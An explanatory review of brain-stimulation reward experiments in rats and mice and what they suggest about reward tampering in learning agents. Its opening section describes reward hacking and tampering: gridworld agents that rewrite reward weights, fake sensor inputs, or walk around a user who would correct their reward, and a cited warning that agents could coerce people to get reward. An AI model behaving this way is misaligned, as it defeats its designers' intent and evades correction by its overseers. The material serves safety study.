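# What direct brain-reward stimulation experiments suggest about reward tampering in learning agents

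## What are brain-reward stimulation and reward tampering, and why are they compared?

Brain-reward stimulation uses electric current or light to activate brain circuits in a way that makes an animal repeat whatever triggered the stimulation. When the animal works the switch itself, researchers call the behaviour self-stimulation. Reward tampering is a problem in artificial intelligence (AI), where many systems learn from a reward signal, a stream of numbers that strengthens some behaviour and weakens the rest. A system tampers when it interferes with the process that produces the signal instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage.

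Brain-reward stimulation experiments began about half a century before research on reward tampering. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that rats would work for current to their own brains. AI writers now often cite this result as a preview of what a capable learning machine would do with access to its own reward. AI research also got the word "wireheading" from these experiments, by way of a 1969 science fiction novella in which Larry Niven coined it. The word is an older name for reward tampering, and authors differ on what it covers.

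### How a lever press becomes a brain event

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a pair of silver wires, each a hundredth of an inch thick and insulated except at the tips, that ran from a plastic holder on a rat's skull deep into its brain. When the rat stepped on a pedal, a weak alternating current of between 5 and 100 microamperes flowed for at most half a second and fired cells half a millimetre or more from the tip. The pedal delivered only this stimulation, never food or water, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more.

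Olds distinguished rewarding, neutral and punishing currents by counting how often rats pressed the pedal that delivered them. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. The first-hour count was higher because the pedal was where they stood to look out of the box's only opening. With a rewarding current, they pressed 200 times or more even in the first hour. With a punishing one, they pressed two or three times in the whole test. In this literature, then, calling a current a "reward" initially means that the animal acts to get it again. Press counts alone don't show what, if anything, the rat feels.

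Current from an electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip. Optogenetic stimulation is newer and more selective. Researchers use a virus to make one type of neuron sensitive to light, implant a thin optical fibre close to those neurons, and let the animal switch on a laser. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, for instance, rats that poked their noses into one port got a one-second train of 20 light pulses, each five milliseconds long, while poking a second port had no effect.

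Rewarding sites are common in the rat brain. Olds described an early survey with 76 electrodes at more or less random points in the midbrain and forebrain: 36 of them produced approach, 11 produced avoidance, and the rest had no motivational effect. Most later work concentrates on a few connected places:

- The septal area lies towards the front of the brain. An X-ray suggested that the electrode in the very first rat sat in or near it, according to Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.
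- The lateral hypothalamus lies further back, deep at the base of the brain.
- The medial forebrain bundle is a cable of nerve fibres that passes through the lateral hypothalamus and links the forebrain with the brainstem. In the rat it has at least 50 components.
- The midbrain dopamine neurons, many of them in a region called the ventral tegmental area (VTA), send fibres forward through the bundle and release the chemical messenger dopamine.

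Researchers often stimulate the medial forebrain bundle because this produces strong and reliable responding, as *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* notes. In *Hippocampal Discoveries*, Rolls reports finding rewarding sites in primates too, in the lateral hypothalamus, along the bundle, and in the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala. Stimulating any one of these sites activated neurons in all of them.

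Electrical and optical stimulation start with different cells, so "stimulating the reward centre" can mean at least two different experiments. Brief pulses of current most readily excite nerve fibres with a fatty insulating sheath. Pallikaras and Shizgal report evidence that the fibres directly responsible for the rewarding effect in the bundle are mostly of this kind and do not release dopamine. The dopamine fibres, which are thin and have no sheath, need much more current.

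### Reward in a learning machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the system that learns and acts) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without being shown the right move. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use a toy world where an agent walks around a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The agent can push either by walking into it. Some squares form a goal area, where the designer wants diamonds but no rocks.

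The *state* is the arrangement of the grid at one moment: where the agent stands and where each stone lies. An *action* is a step in some direction. The *reward function* is the rule that turns the state into a number, in this case

R = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area),

and the *reward signal* is the number that comes out at each step. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. Learning consists of changing the policy so that more reward comes in over time.

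*Value* is the total reward that the agent can expect from a given state onwards. A common way to write it is

V(state) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Say the only diamond lies one push away from the goal area. The reward at this moment is 0. After the push it will be 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 and no end to the game the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10.

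Agents have to estimate such values from experience, and many algorithms do this using a *reward prediction error*, which is the reward just received, plus the discounted value now expected to follow, minus the value the agent had predicted. If the agent's estimate was 4, the push produces an error of 1 + (0.9 × 10) − 4 = 6, and the algorithm raises the estimate. Once the estimate reaches 10, the error is zero and the estimate stops changing, even though the agent still receives the reward.

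Some agents also learn a model of their environment, which lets them predict what an action will do before they take it. An agent without a model has to take the action at least once, perhaps by accident, before reward can strengthen it.

### Tampering with the diamond count

All this assumes that the reward function outputs the number the designer would have wanted. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption. They distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward, which the agent receives, and they put parts of the reward process inside the grid, where the agent can reach them.

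One version lets the agent change the reward function itself. Two extra squares hold the weights on rocks and on diamonds, and each weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. The policy that collects the most observed reward sets both weights to +1 and then pushes every rock and diamond into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, this would raise the highest possible observed reward from 1 to 3 per step, but it would also put two rocks in the goal area that the designer didn't want there.

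In another version, the agent can tamper with the function's inputs but not the function itself. The function now counts diamonds through a camera that shows only four squares, and the agent can add a fake diamond to the picture by stepping on a special square. The agent fills the view with four fakes and then walks to the goal area, where the function still works as designed but counts the fakes as real diamonds.

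An agent can also tamper with its reward through the people who supply feedback. The grid with the adjustable weights also contains a user. The weights start out wrong, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it, and the user corrects them if the agent passes by. An agent that walks around the user keeps collecting reward for rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and class it with changes to the reward function, since the user's corrections shape that function. Real people can be influenced in more ways than this simulated user. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), one of several works to repeat a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues, quotes them as saying that a person in the reward loop gives an agent an "incentive to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". Everitt and colleagues mention a milder case, only as a hypothesis, in which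 social media algorithms influence their users' moods to generate more "likes".

Everitt and colleagues state that whether a square in the grid counts as part of the reward function depends on how one interprets the environment and on which conditions the designer assumed would hold. The mechanics of the grid don't determine this, so the same movement could count as tampering in one set-up and as ordinary work in another.

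Ordinary reward hacking needs no interference of this sort. Suppose the designer had rewarded each *entry* of a diamond into the goal area, instead of rewarding diamonds for lying there. An agent could push a single diamond in and out repeatedly and collect reward without limit. It would leave the weights, the camera and the user unchanged, and would only be exploiting a rule that described the job poorly. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, calls this kind of behaviour "farming" and gives the example of an agent that keeps dropping a key and picking it up because each pick-up earns reward. He reserves "wireheading" for an agent that presses a button to reset the internal needs on which its reward depends, which counts as tampering with an input in the scheme of Everitt and colleagues.

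Other authors define these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for changes to the reward function or its output, and they distinguish reward tampering from gaming a badly written reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) treat wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement. Whichever terms one uses, the two problems need different fixes. A better-specified reward would stop the agent from moving the diamond in and out, but not from putting the photograph on the lens. To prevent the second, Africa and Ting argue, designers need systems in which the agent cannot come to control its own reward signal.

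### The comparison with the rats

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes one of the fuller comparisons in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). His chapter on "self-delusion" opens with Olds and Milner's rats and adds that in later experiments rats preferred stimulation to food "to the point of starvation". He argues that mammal brains generate reward and aversion signals that set the animal's motives. The reward signals normally accompany things that are good for the animal or its species, such as eating and reproducing. A wire in the right place produces the signal without the food, and the animal's behaviour follows the signal. An AI system's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, plays a similar role, so if something can corrupt that function, the system's behaviour may depart from its purpose in the same way. Hibbard acknowledges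 that mammal brains do not fit the formal definition of an agent he uses in the rest of the book.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considered the "delusion box", a device from a formal model by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that lets an agent alter its own observations and rewards. He called the box a "precise analogy" to the lever a rat presses to stimulate its own brain when the agent is a reinforcement learner, since in both cases the learner's action directly raises its reward. He wrote that no such precise analogy is possible for an agent without a reward signal.

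Most texts mention the rats more briefly. Africa and Ting trace the term "wireheading" to animals that compulsively stimulated themselves instead of pursuing natural rewards like food. Everitt and colleagues list the rats as a "real" case of tampering with a reward function, alongside several hypothetical ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the rats under the heading "Rats Chose Reward Over Survival" and presents their behaviour as the logical result of optimising a reward signal that doesn't capture what people wanted.

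These accounts disagree about how far the rats went. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says researchers had to disconnect some animals to keep them from starving. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading*, an introduction for general readers, says some rats pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst. Everitt and colleagues say the rats forgot to eat and sleep. The discrepancy matters because the strength of the analogy depends on the starvation, and an animal's willingness to starve depends on what else it could reach and for how long.

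Claims about machines can be just as strong. The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid with a square that lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest number the program can handle, about 10¹⁶. Its documentation calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational choice for anyone who wants to maximise reward.

To get from a rat at a pedal to a machine that seizes its own reward signal, one has to assume three things.

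1. The electrode delivers reward. In a learning machine, reward is one well-defined number. In a brain, the current might stand in for that number, for a prediction error, for the pleasure a reward gives or for the pull it exerts. The difference is large: an artificial prediction error that never fell to zero would go on raising the estimated value of a lever press long after an ordinary reward had stopped teaching anything. Experiments that separate pleasure, motivation and learning can test this assumption.

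2. Animals prefer the stimulation to everything else. Press counts from a box with one pedal and nothing else to do cannot establish that. The test is to make an animal choose, pay or wait, to move the electrode and see whether the behaviour changes, and to ask the few human patients who have held the switch.

3. An artificial learner would do the same. The rat had help, after all: an experimenter implanted the wire and built the pedal, and the rat had only to step on it. A machine would have to come across its own pedal by trial and error or plan its way to one, and Hibbard's exception for agents without reward signals suggests that the design of the agent matters too. Formal models can establish when tampering would bring the most reward. Whether actual learning systems get that far is a matter for experiments on the systems themselves.

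## What did animals do when they could stimulate their own brains freely?

The first rat had no lever, and James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, switched the current on himself. It was late 1953, and Olds meant to study a system in the midbrain that controls sleep and waking. He first wanted to know whether a current there was attractive, unpleasant or neutral to the rat. If he expected anything, it was that the rat would dislike it. A group at Yale had just found places in the cat's brain where stimulation made the animal avoid whatever brought it on.

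*Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1956), an article for general readers, describes one rat's response to brain stimulation, and *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints the passage. The rat wandered about a large box with labelled corners. Olds gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A, and it kept coming back. Later that day it went somewhere else and fell asleep, but the next day it seemed even more interested in corner A. Olds at first put this down to curiosity, but then he began giving the rat a small shock for every step it took towards corner B, and it got there within five minutes. He could steer it to almost any spot in the box this way. On a T-shaped platform, the rat learned to turn right for the current and, when he reversed the rule, eventually learned to turn left.

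Norgren (2015), a former graduate student in Olds's laboratory, calls the discovery "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight" in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*. Olds was still learning the surgery from a graduate student, Peter Milner, and his electrode ended up well forward of its target. The rat died before anyone could examine its brain. The result was also hard to repeat. In a second article also titled *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds (1970) recalled that some animals with electrodes aimed at or near the same point favoured the current, while others reacted as if it were unpleasant. He and Milner needed a way to compare different sites in the brain.

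### Scores by electrode site

They chose a lever box, which Milner had to build because the laboratory didn't own one. The box was very small and the lever very large so that any rat would press it fairly often by accident, which let the experimenters see the rate fall as well as rise.

The 1954 experiment used fifteen male rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. On each day of testing, the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the researchers divided each session into 30-second intervals and counted the share in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for British students, gives the scores for the first six hours with the current on, alongside those with it off.

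| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
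| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Seven of the fifteen rats clearly worked for the current: the four with septal electrodes, the two with cingulate electrodes and the one with an electrode in the mammillothalamic tract. The two rats with medial geniculate electrodes left the lever alone until it stopped delivering current. Olds and Milner described the control that stimulation had over behaviour as "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used" only for the septal rats.

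The scores are also a poor measure of how fast the rats pressed, because a rat that pressed once every 30 seconds would score 100%, the same as one that pressed every second.

### Thousands of presses an hour

The first rat in the lever box pressed about once every five seconds. When Olds turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep.

Much higher numbers soon followed. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure, credits the 1956 article with the report that some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. In his 1958 review of self-stimulation Olds gave rates by location, and they vary enormously:

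- up to 7,000 an hour in one part of the tegmentum, in the midbrain;
- often around 5,000 an hour in the posterior hypothalamus;
- 400 to 1,100 an hour in the anterior hypothalamus;
- from about 3,000 an hour down to about 200 in regions further forward.

*Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a mid-1960s review from the University of Michigan, reports that animals pressed 10,000 times an hour to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus, but about 500 times an hour to stimulate areas near the olfactory cortex.

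Olds had a mechanical explanation for these rates. A stronger current reaches cells further from the electrode's tip, so he raised the current in steps and watched the rate. In some places the rate kept climbing, which suggested successive rings of reward cells around the tip. In the septal area it jumped to about 500 an hour at a low current and stayed there, even at 15 times that current. Olds concluded that only a thin band of tissue there was rewarding, and that the top rate at any site probably depends on how many such rings surround the electrode. On this account, a rate of 5,000 an hour reflects how much reward tissue the current reaches as well as how keen the animal is.

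How long the rats kept pressing also depended on where the electrode was. When Olds tested animals for an hour a day, most kept the same rate for as many days or months as he tested them. When they could press continuously for 48 hours, their behavior differed by electrode site. One rat with an electrode in the anterior hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Olds presented this as typical of hypothalamic sites. A rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day.

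The early survey of 76 scattered electrodes shows the general effects of stimulation better than the hypothalamic rats that popular accounts usually describe. Rats sought the current at 36 of the 76 sites, and only some of those would have produced thousands of presses an hour. By 1970 Olds's estimate was lower, with a quarter to a third of the points tested rewarding and about one in 12 clearly aversive. He counted a press every ten seconds as mild reward. Even so, a third of the brain is a lot of tissue, and mapping in rabbits, cats, dogs, monkeys and humans pointed to the same regions.

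### Was it only frantic activity?

Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the rats were seeking anything. The current might merely have excited them, so that in a tiny box with a huge lever they would press it whatever they were trying to do. Or each shock might have left something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. In that case, a rat would keep pressing once it had been shocked, but would have no reason to press before the first shock.

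Olds tested both ideas in a maze with the pedal at the far end. One group of rats ran for brain stimulation and another for food, and both had gone 24 hours without eating. The stimulation group learned almost as fast as the food group and by the end ran just as fast. Their first run of each day came about 24 hours after the last shock, when any itch should have been gone. That run took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Random excitement would not make rats run the maze faster each day, so these animals had learned where the stimulation was and were going to get it.

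That result makes the rats more comparable to a learning machine, since they did more than repeat a movement they had just made. But the experimenters had put the pedal at the end of the maze, and the rats learned the route by running it.

### Where the story of pressing until death comes from

In the best-known account of these experiments, repeated by AISafety.info and many other introductions, the rat keeps pressing until it dies. In a milder account, from a teaching document by ENS Lyon, a French university, the rat stimulates itself without pause and no longer takes the time to eat. That document places the electrode in the septal area, but in Olds's own long sessions, rats stimulated there pressed less as time went on. The document seems to have combined the electrode site from the 1954 discovery with the endurance of rats stimulated in the hypothalamus.

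In the record that Olds published, the exhausted rat went to sleep, but his wording may have helped spread the story that rats stimulated themselves to death. He wrote in 1958 that rats with hypothalamic electrodes kept responding "as long as physiological endurance permitted", and according to the Michigan review they stopped only at physical exhaustion. A reader could easily take this to mean that the rats continued until they died.

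The starvation story comes from a different kind of experiment, which Olds described in 1970. Rats had 45 minutes a day in a box with a food pedal, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When the experimenter added a second pedal for brain stimulation, the rats gave up food almost entirely. Olds wrote that they "would have died of starvation but for the benign intervention of the experimenter". *On the neural computation of utility*, a later paper on brain-stimulation reward, likewise cites rats that gave up their only daily chance to eat. The version in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, in which researchers had to disconnect some animals, is therefore much closer to Olds's account than the version in which the animals die.

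Olds's rats had only 45 minutes a day to choose between food and stimulation, so their near-starvation doesn't establish what a rat would do with free access to both. A rat that spent that time pressing for stimulation got no food until the next day. With access to both at any hour, it could have pressed for a while and then eaten.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons alone

An electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, so none of this work could establish which cells the rats were working to activate. To narrow this down, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, which lies next to the VTA in the midbrain. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, they made these neurons sensitive to light in eight mice and gave four control mice a virus that only made the cells fluoresce.

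Nobody had trained the mice to press a lever or restricted their food. Each box had two levers. Pressing either one made both retract for five seconds, but only the active lever also turned on the laser, which flashed 50 times a second during that time. The mice with light-sensitive neurons quickly came to prefer the active lever, and the controls did not. When the researchers switched which lever was active for three of the mice, all three changed their preference.

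Rossi and colleagues found that activating one type of neuron was enough to teach animals a new action. This is stronger evidence than it may appear, because in another study they mention, stimulating dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice with light only revived a nose-poking habit that the mice had already learned and lost.

To test for satiation, Rossi and colleagues gave the mice a second hour-long session about five minutes after the first. A mouse that had just eaten for an hour would work less for food, but these mice pressed as much as before. The researchers say stimulation could maintain pressing "indefinitely", but two hours is little evidence for that. Olds's septal rats also looked tireless when he tested them for an hour a day. The press counts aren't directly comparable with Olds's, because the mice's levers retracted for five seconds after each press, limiting each mouse to 720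 presses an hour.

The mice adjusted their pressing when its consequences changed. When the laser stopped working, they quit almost at once, faster than animals usually do when food stops coming. When the researchers delivered light only if a mouse left the lever alone, pressing fell over three sessions. When the laser stayed on for as long as a mouse held the lever down, the mice learned to hold it for less time. Rossi and colleagues take this as evidence that the light did not produce an immediate pleasure that the mice wanted to prolong, although they can't exclude a pleasure that arrives later or comes from the signal's sudden fall.

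Animals in such experiments respond vigorously partly because of the sensory cues that accompany the stimulation. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats that got a cue with the laser made many more extra nose-pokes than rats that got the laser alone. They made these extra pokes while the laser was already on, when poking earned nothing.

Rossi and colleagues also increased the number of presses that four mice needed to make for each burst of light, from one to three and then to five. The mice pressed correspondingly more, and the number of bursts they received stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the mice were aiming for a certain rate of stimulation and adjusted their effort to get it. Stein and Ray (1959) had seen something similar with electrodes in rats. Their rats had two levers that gave identical bursts, but one lever slightly raised the current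 for the next burst and the other slightly lowered it. By switching between the levers, two rats kept the current within a fairly narrow range for four and six hours, although they could have kept raising it.

The mice would do only so much work for a burst of stimulation. In a further test, each burst required five more presses than the last, and the mice soon began to press less.

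## What would animals give up for stimulation?

The first rat that Olds stimulated was the first to choose between current and food. In his 1956 article, Olds describes depriving the rat of food for 24 hours and then putting it on the T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. The current came on halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, always stopped there, and never went on to the food.

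The mash test involved only one rat, one electrode and one day of hunger. Later experimenters used more animals, compared electrode sites, let the animals get hungrier, and in some cases made them endure pain to get the stimulation.

### Food or stimulation

Later reviews cite Routtenberg and Lindy's (1965) *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation on bar* for self-starvation. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food and could also get stimulation through electrodes in the septal area or the hypothalamus. Shizgal's *Brain Stimulation Reward* reports that rats worked for the stimulation instead of eating, and starved.

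Shizgal also states that the stimulation was strong and that the rats could get food only in the chamber where they could also get stimulation. Popular accounts tend to omit these conditions.

Spies (1965) made hungry rats choose between food and stimulation on each trial. Rats with rewarding electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred the stimulation, even after long periods without food. Rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference.

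Researchers at the time called the lateral hypothalamus the brain's "feeding center", and Spies suggested that the current there set off the signals that a meal normally produces. If so, the hypothalamic rats ignored food because their brains responded as if they had just eaten, and they were not really giving anything up. Routtenberg and Lindy proposed instead that current in this region can suppress eating by altering body temperature or blood glucose, or by making the animal more active.

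### Does the current switch off hunger?

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested these ideas on 16 rats, using water as well as food. If the stimulation creates a false signal of fullness, a rat should neglect food but not water. If it is simply a stronger reward, a rat that gives up one should give up the other too.

The rats went without water for 23 and a half hours a day and spent the other half hour in a box where they could press a lever for it. Once their pressing was steady, Rossi and Stutz switched on a second lever, on the opposite wall, that delivered brain stimulation. For four days the rats could press either lever. After two weeks with free food and water, the same rats repeated the procedure with food pellets. Rossi and Stutz counted a rat as depriving itself if its pressing for food or water stayed below half the earlier rate on all four days and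 showed no sign of recovering.

Eight rats gave up water almost completely and also gave up food. The other eight kept pressing for both at a steady rate.

Stimulation might still have suppressed both hunger and thirst, so Rossi and Stutz added a control. During the four days of choice, they had taped the timing of every burst each rat earned. They later disconnected the stimulation lever and played the tape back, so each rat got the same pattern of bursts without working for it. Pressing for food and water did not fall significantly in either group. The rats that had ignored food while earning stimulation worked for food as usual when they no longer had to press for stimulation.

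This is hard to reconcile with either of the earlier explanations. If the current mimicked a full stomach, or disturbed the rat's metabolism enough to suppress eating, it should have done so whoever operated the switch. Rossi and Stutz also stimulated each rat for ten 30-second periods with food, water and wooden blocks within reach. None of the rats ate, drank or gnawed during the stimulation, so there was no sign that the electrodes were directly causing hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the stimulation competed with food and water because of its strength as a reward.

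The playback test also changes what the starvation result means. These rats were still hungry, and they would eat while receiving stimulation. They stopped eating when each burst required a press at the far side of the box and they had only half an hour for both pressing and eating.

### Why only some rats starved

Of the eight rats that deprived themselves, seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle and one had an electrode in the ventral tegmental area, where the bundle's fibres converge. None of the eight that kept eating and drinking had an electrode in the bundle. Three had electrodes near the lateral hypothalamus, and the other five had electrodes further forward. Rossi and Stutz note that earlier self-starvation studies, including Routtenberg and Lindy's, also found the effect mainly in the bundle.

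The electrode's site may matter only because it determines how strong the reward is. The self-depriving rats had pressed much faster for stimulation than the others before they had to choose. Rossi and Stutz point out that the bundle is tightly packed where it passes through the lateral hypothalamus, so an electrode there excites many of its fibres, while in the septal and preoptic areas it has split into smaller strands. They could not separate the effect of site from the effect of reward strength, because that required a site outside the bundle that supported equally fast pressing, and nobody had reported one.

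Whichever explanation is right, a rat can find stimulation at a site rewarding and still prefer food. Rossi and Stutz had already excluded every rat that pressed fewer than 50 times in ten minutes, including six of the 14 in their first batch. All 16 rats in the choice tests therefore worked readily for stimulation, but half of them still preferred to eat.

The short feeding window, only 30 minutes a day in Rossi and Stutz's study, contributed too, as it had in the starvation experiment that Olds described. Such schedules can be dangerous even without brain stimulation. In 1967 Routtenberg and Kuznesof put rats that lived in running wheels and received no stimulation on a restricted feeding schedule. Boakes, who later studied the same procedure, notes that many rats on it lose weight progressively, and that Routtenberg and Kuznesof also called this "self-starvation".

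The schedule can't fully explain the starvation, because half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept pressing steadily for food on the same schedule. Rats starved only when the electrode had a strong effect and the session was short. The experiments therefore support only the claim that some rats, with electrodes in one fibre bundle, will spend a short daily session on stimulation even though that session is their only chance to eat. They don't show that rats in general prefer stimulation to food.

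Other work suggests that the brain weighs stimulation against natural rewards on a common scale. Shizgal cites a 1991 study in which Green and Rachlin found that stimulation of the bundle is an economic substitute for food and water, meaning that an animal that gets less of one makes up for it with the other. Stimulation replaced lost food or water as effectively as more of the same would have. In experiments by Conover and Shizgal, the rewarding effects of the current and of a sweet or salty drink competed with each other and also added together. If the brain does use a common scale, a weak current should lose to a good meal, as it did for half of Rossi and Stutz's rats.

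### Crossing an electrified floor

A hungry rat that skips a meal feels the consequences gradually, whereas a shock hurts immediately. In a test Olds described in 1958, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever. To get three more bursts, it had to cross a metal grid to a second lever, then cross back for the next three. The grid shocked its feet, and Olds raised the shock until the rat refused to cross.

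Well-fed rats crossing for stimulation put up with far more shock than rats that had gone 24 hours without food and were crossing to eat. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. In his 1970 article, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, he raised the figure to four times the shock a normal hungry rat would tolerate and dropped the qualifier "in some cases".

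Either ratio is impressive, especially since the stimulated rats had not been deprived of anything. But the comparison was with one day of food deprivation, and a rat that had gone two or three days without food might have crossed for it at a higher shock. The test was also designed to end when the shock became more painful than the rat would accept.

Olds reported how much pain the rats would take for stimulation, but not how much this varied between rats. Later experiments with light-activated dopamine neurons have focused mainly on that variation.

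### Mice that quit and mice that persevered

In 2018 Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and others at the University of Geneva published a study of 109 mice that could press a lever to stimulate dopamine neurons in their own VTA with a laser. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) reports that the mice pressed the lever avidly in 40-minute daily sessions over almost two weeks, and that on the following days about one reward in three came with a brief electric shock to the feet.

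About 40% of the mice, which the researchers called "renouncers", cut their pressing sharply. The other 60%, the "perseverers", kept stimulating themselves despite the shocks.

The Geneva group saw little evidence that the perseverers found the laser more rewarding. Before the shocks began, the two groups of mice had stimulated themselves about equally often. They had also worked equally hard in a test where each reward required more presses than the last. A mouse's perseverance also didn't depend on how many of its dopamine neurons the researchers had made sensitive to light. But the difference between mice was stable. When the researchers repeated the shock test on 26 of them over two months, those that had persevered most in the first round tended to do so in the last.

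An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015), examined the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decision-making. Neurons there were unusually excitable in punishment-resistant mice, and quieting them reduced compulsive self-stimulation. The 2018 study traced the effect to the connections from this region to the dorsal striatum, which takes part in voluntary action. In perseverers, activity in this pathway rose just before the mouse pressed the lever. Brain slices showed that these connections had become stronger in perseverers, while they were weak in renouncers, in untrained mice, and in mice that had received shocks but could not use the lever.

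A stronger connection might have been a by-product of perseverance, so the researchers changed it directly. They did this in three ways:

- Light that briefly silenced the orbitofrontal neurons made perseverers press less. In one test with 13 mice, self-stimulation under threat of shock fell from 73% of the unpunished rate to 46%. The effect ended when the silencing did.
- One minute of rapid stimulation, at 20 pulses a second, strengthened the connections in renouncers. These mice then began to persevere.
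- Five minutes of slow stimulation, at one pulse a second, weakened the connections in perseverers when the researchers also blocked one type of dopamine receptor. These mice then became less willing to risk a shock.

According to Nature News, strengthening or weakening the connections changed the mice's behaviour for six days. Neither treatment altered how much the mice stimulated themselves when there was no risk of a shock. The connections therefore seem to affect how a mouse acts when the reward comes with pain, and to have little effect on how rewarding the laser is.

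### The same test with cocaine

In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) gave mice intravenous cocaine instead of the laser and again shocked them on every third reward. Only eight of 35 mice kept going despite the shocks. That is close to the proportion in other rodent studies with drugs and the proportion of human users who eventually meet the criteria for compulsive use, both of which are about 20%.

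A larger share of mice thus kept working for direct stimulation of dopamine neurons than for cocaine, but the experiments differed in more than the reward. Cocaine acts slowly and its effects linger, while laser stimulation starts and stops immediately. The mice in the cocaine experiment also had to wait 20 seconds after each infusion before they could earn another.

In the cocaine study, the perseverers' brains diverged from the renouncers' only once reward was combined with punishment. After training, but before any shocks, connections from the orbitofrontal cortex onto one of the two main cell types in the dorsal striatum had strengthened in all the mice. During the punished sessions, the perseverers' connections onto the other cell type strengthened as well, while the renouncers lost the strengthening they had. Self-administration alone had not made these mice compulsive, and how much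 cocaine a mouse took beforehand did not predict which group it would end up in.

### Changing how the brain responds to the shock

If perseverers don't value the stimulation more, they may register the punishment less. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps detect threats and trigger defensive reactions such as freezing and flight.

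In one experiment, mice poked their noses into a hole to get a three-second burst of light to dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA). After training, they had three one-hour sessions in which every third burst came with a half-second shock. Of the first 38 mice, 19 resisted the punishment and 19 were sensitive to it. Both groups gave up at similar points when each burst required more nose-pokes, and they took about the same time to react to pain on a hot plate.

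However, the resistant mice had already been taking more stimulation than the others during training, a difference the Geneva group had not seen in its mice. Yang and colleagues suggest that the resistant mice were more habitual or impulsive from the start. So "equal motivation" here means that the mice would make about the same maximum effort for stimulation, and doesn't rule out other differences that existed before the first shock.

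During punishment, neurons in the superior colliculus responded less in resistant mice than in sensitive ones. To test whether this activity affected resistance, Yang and colleagues gave other mice an engineered receptor in those neurons, so that an injected drug could quiet or excite them. They ran the punishment test before and after giving the drug.

Quieting the neurons raised the number of resistant mice from six of 20 to 16 of 20. Exciting them, in a different set of mice, lowered it from 12 of 24 to seven of 24. Judging from the counts alone, the second change could be due to chance. But the resistant mice took clearly less stimulation under punishment once the drug had excited these neurons, which is stronger evidence. The drug did not change how much the mice worked for light without shocks, or how much they moved.

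The share of mice that accept shocks varies a good deal between experiments, and even between groups in one laboratory:

| Study | Reward | Mice that persevered under shock |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva group, 2018 | Light to dopamine neurons | About 60% of 109 |
| Pascoli and colleagues | Cocaine | 8 of 35 |
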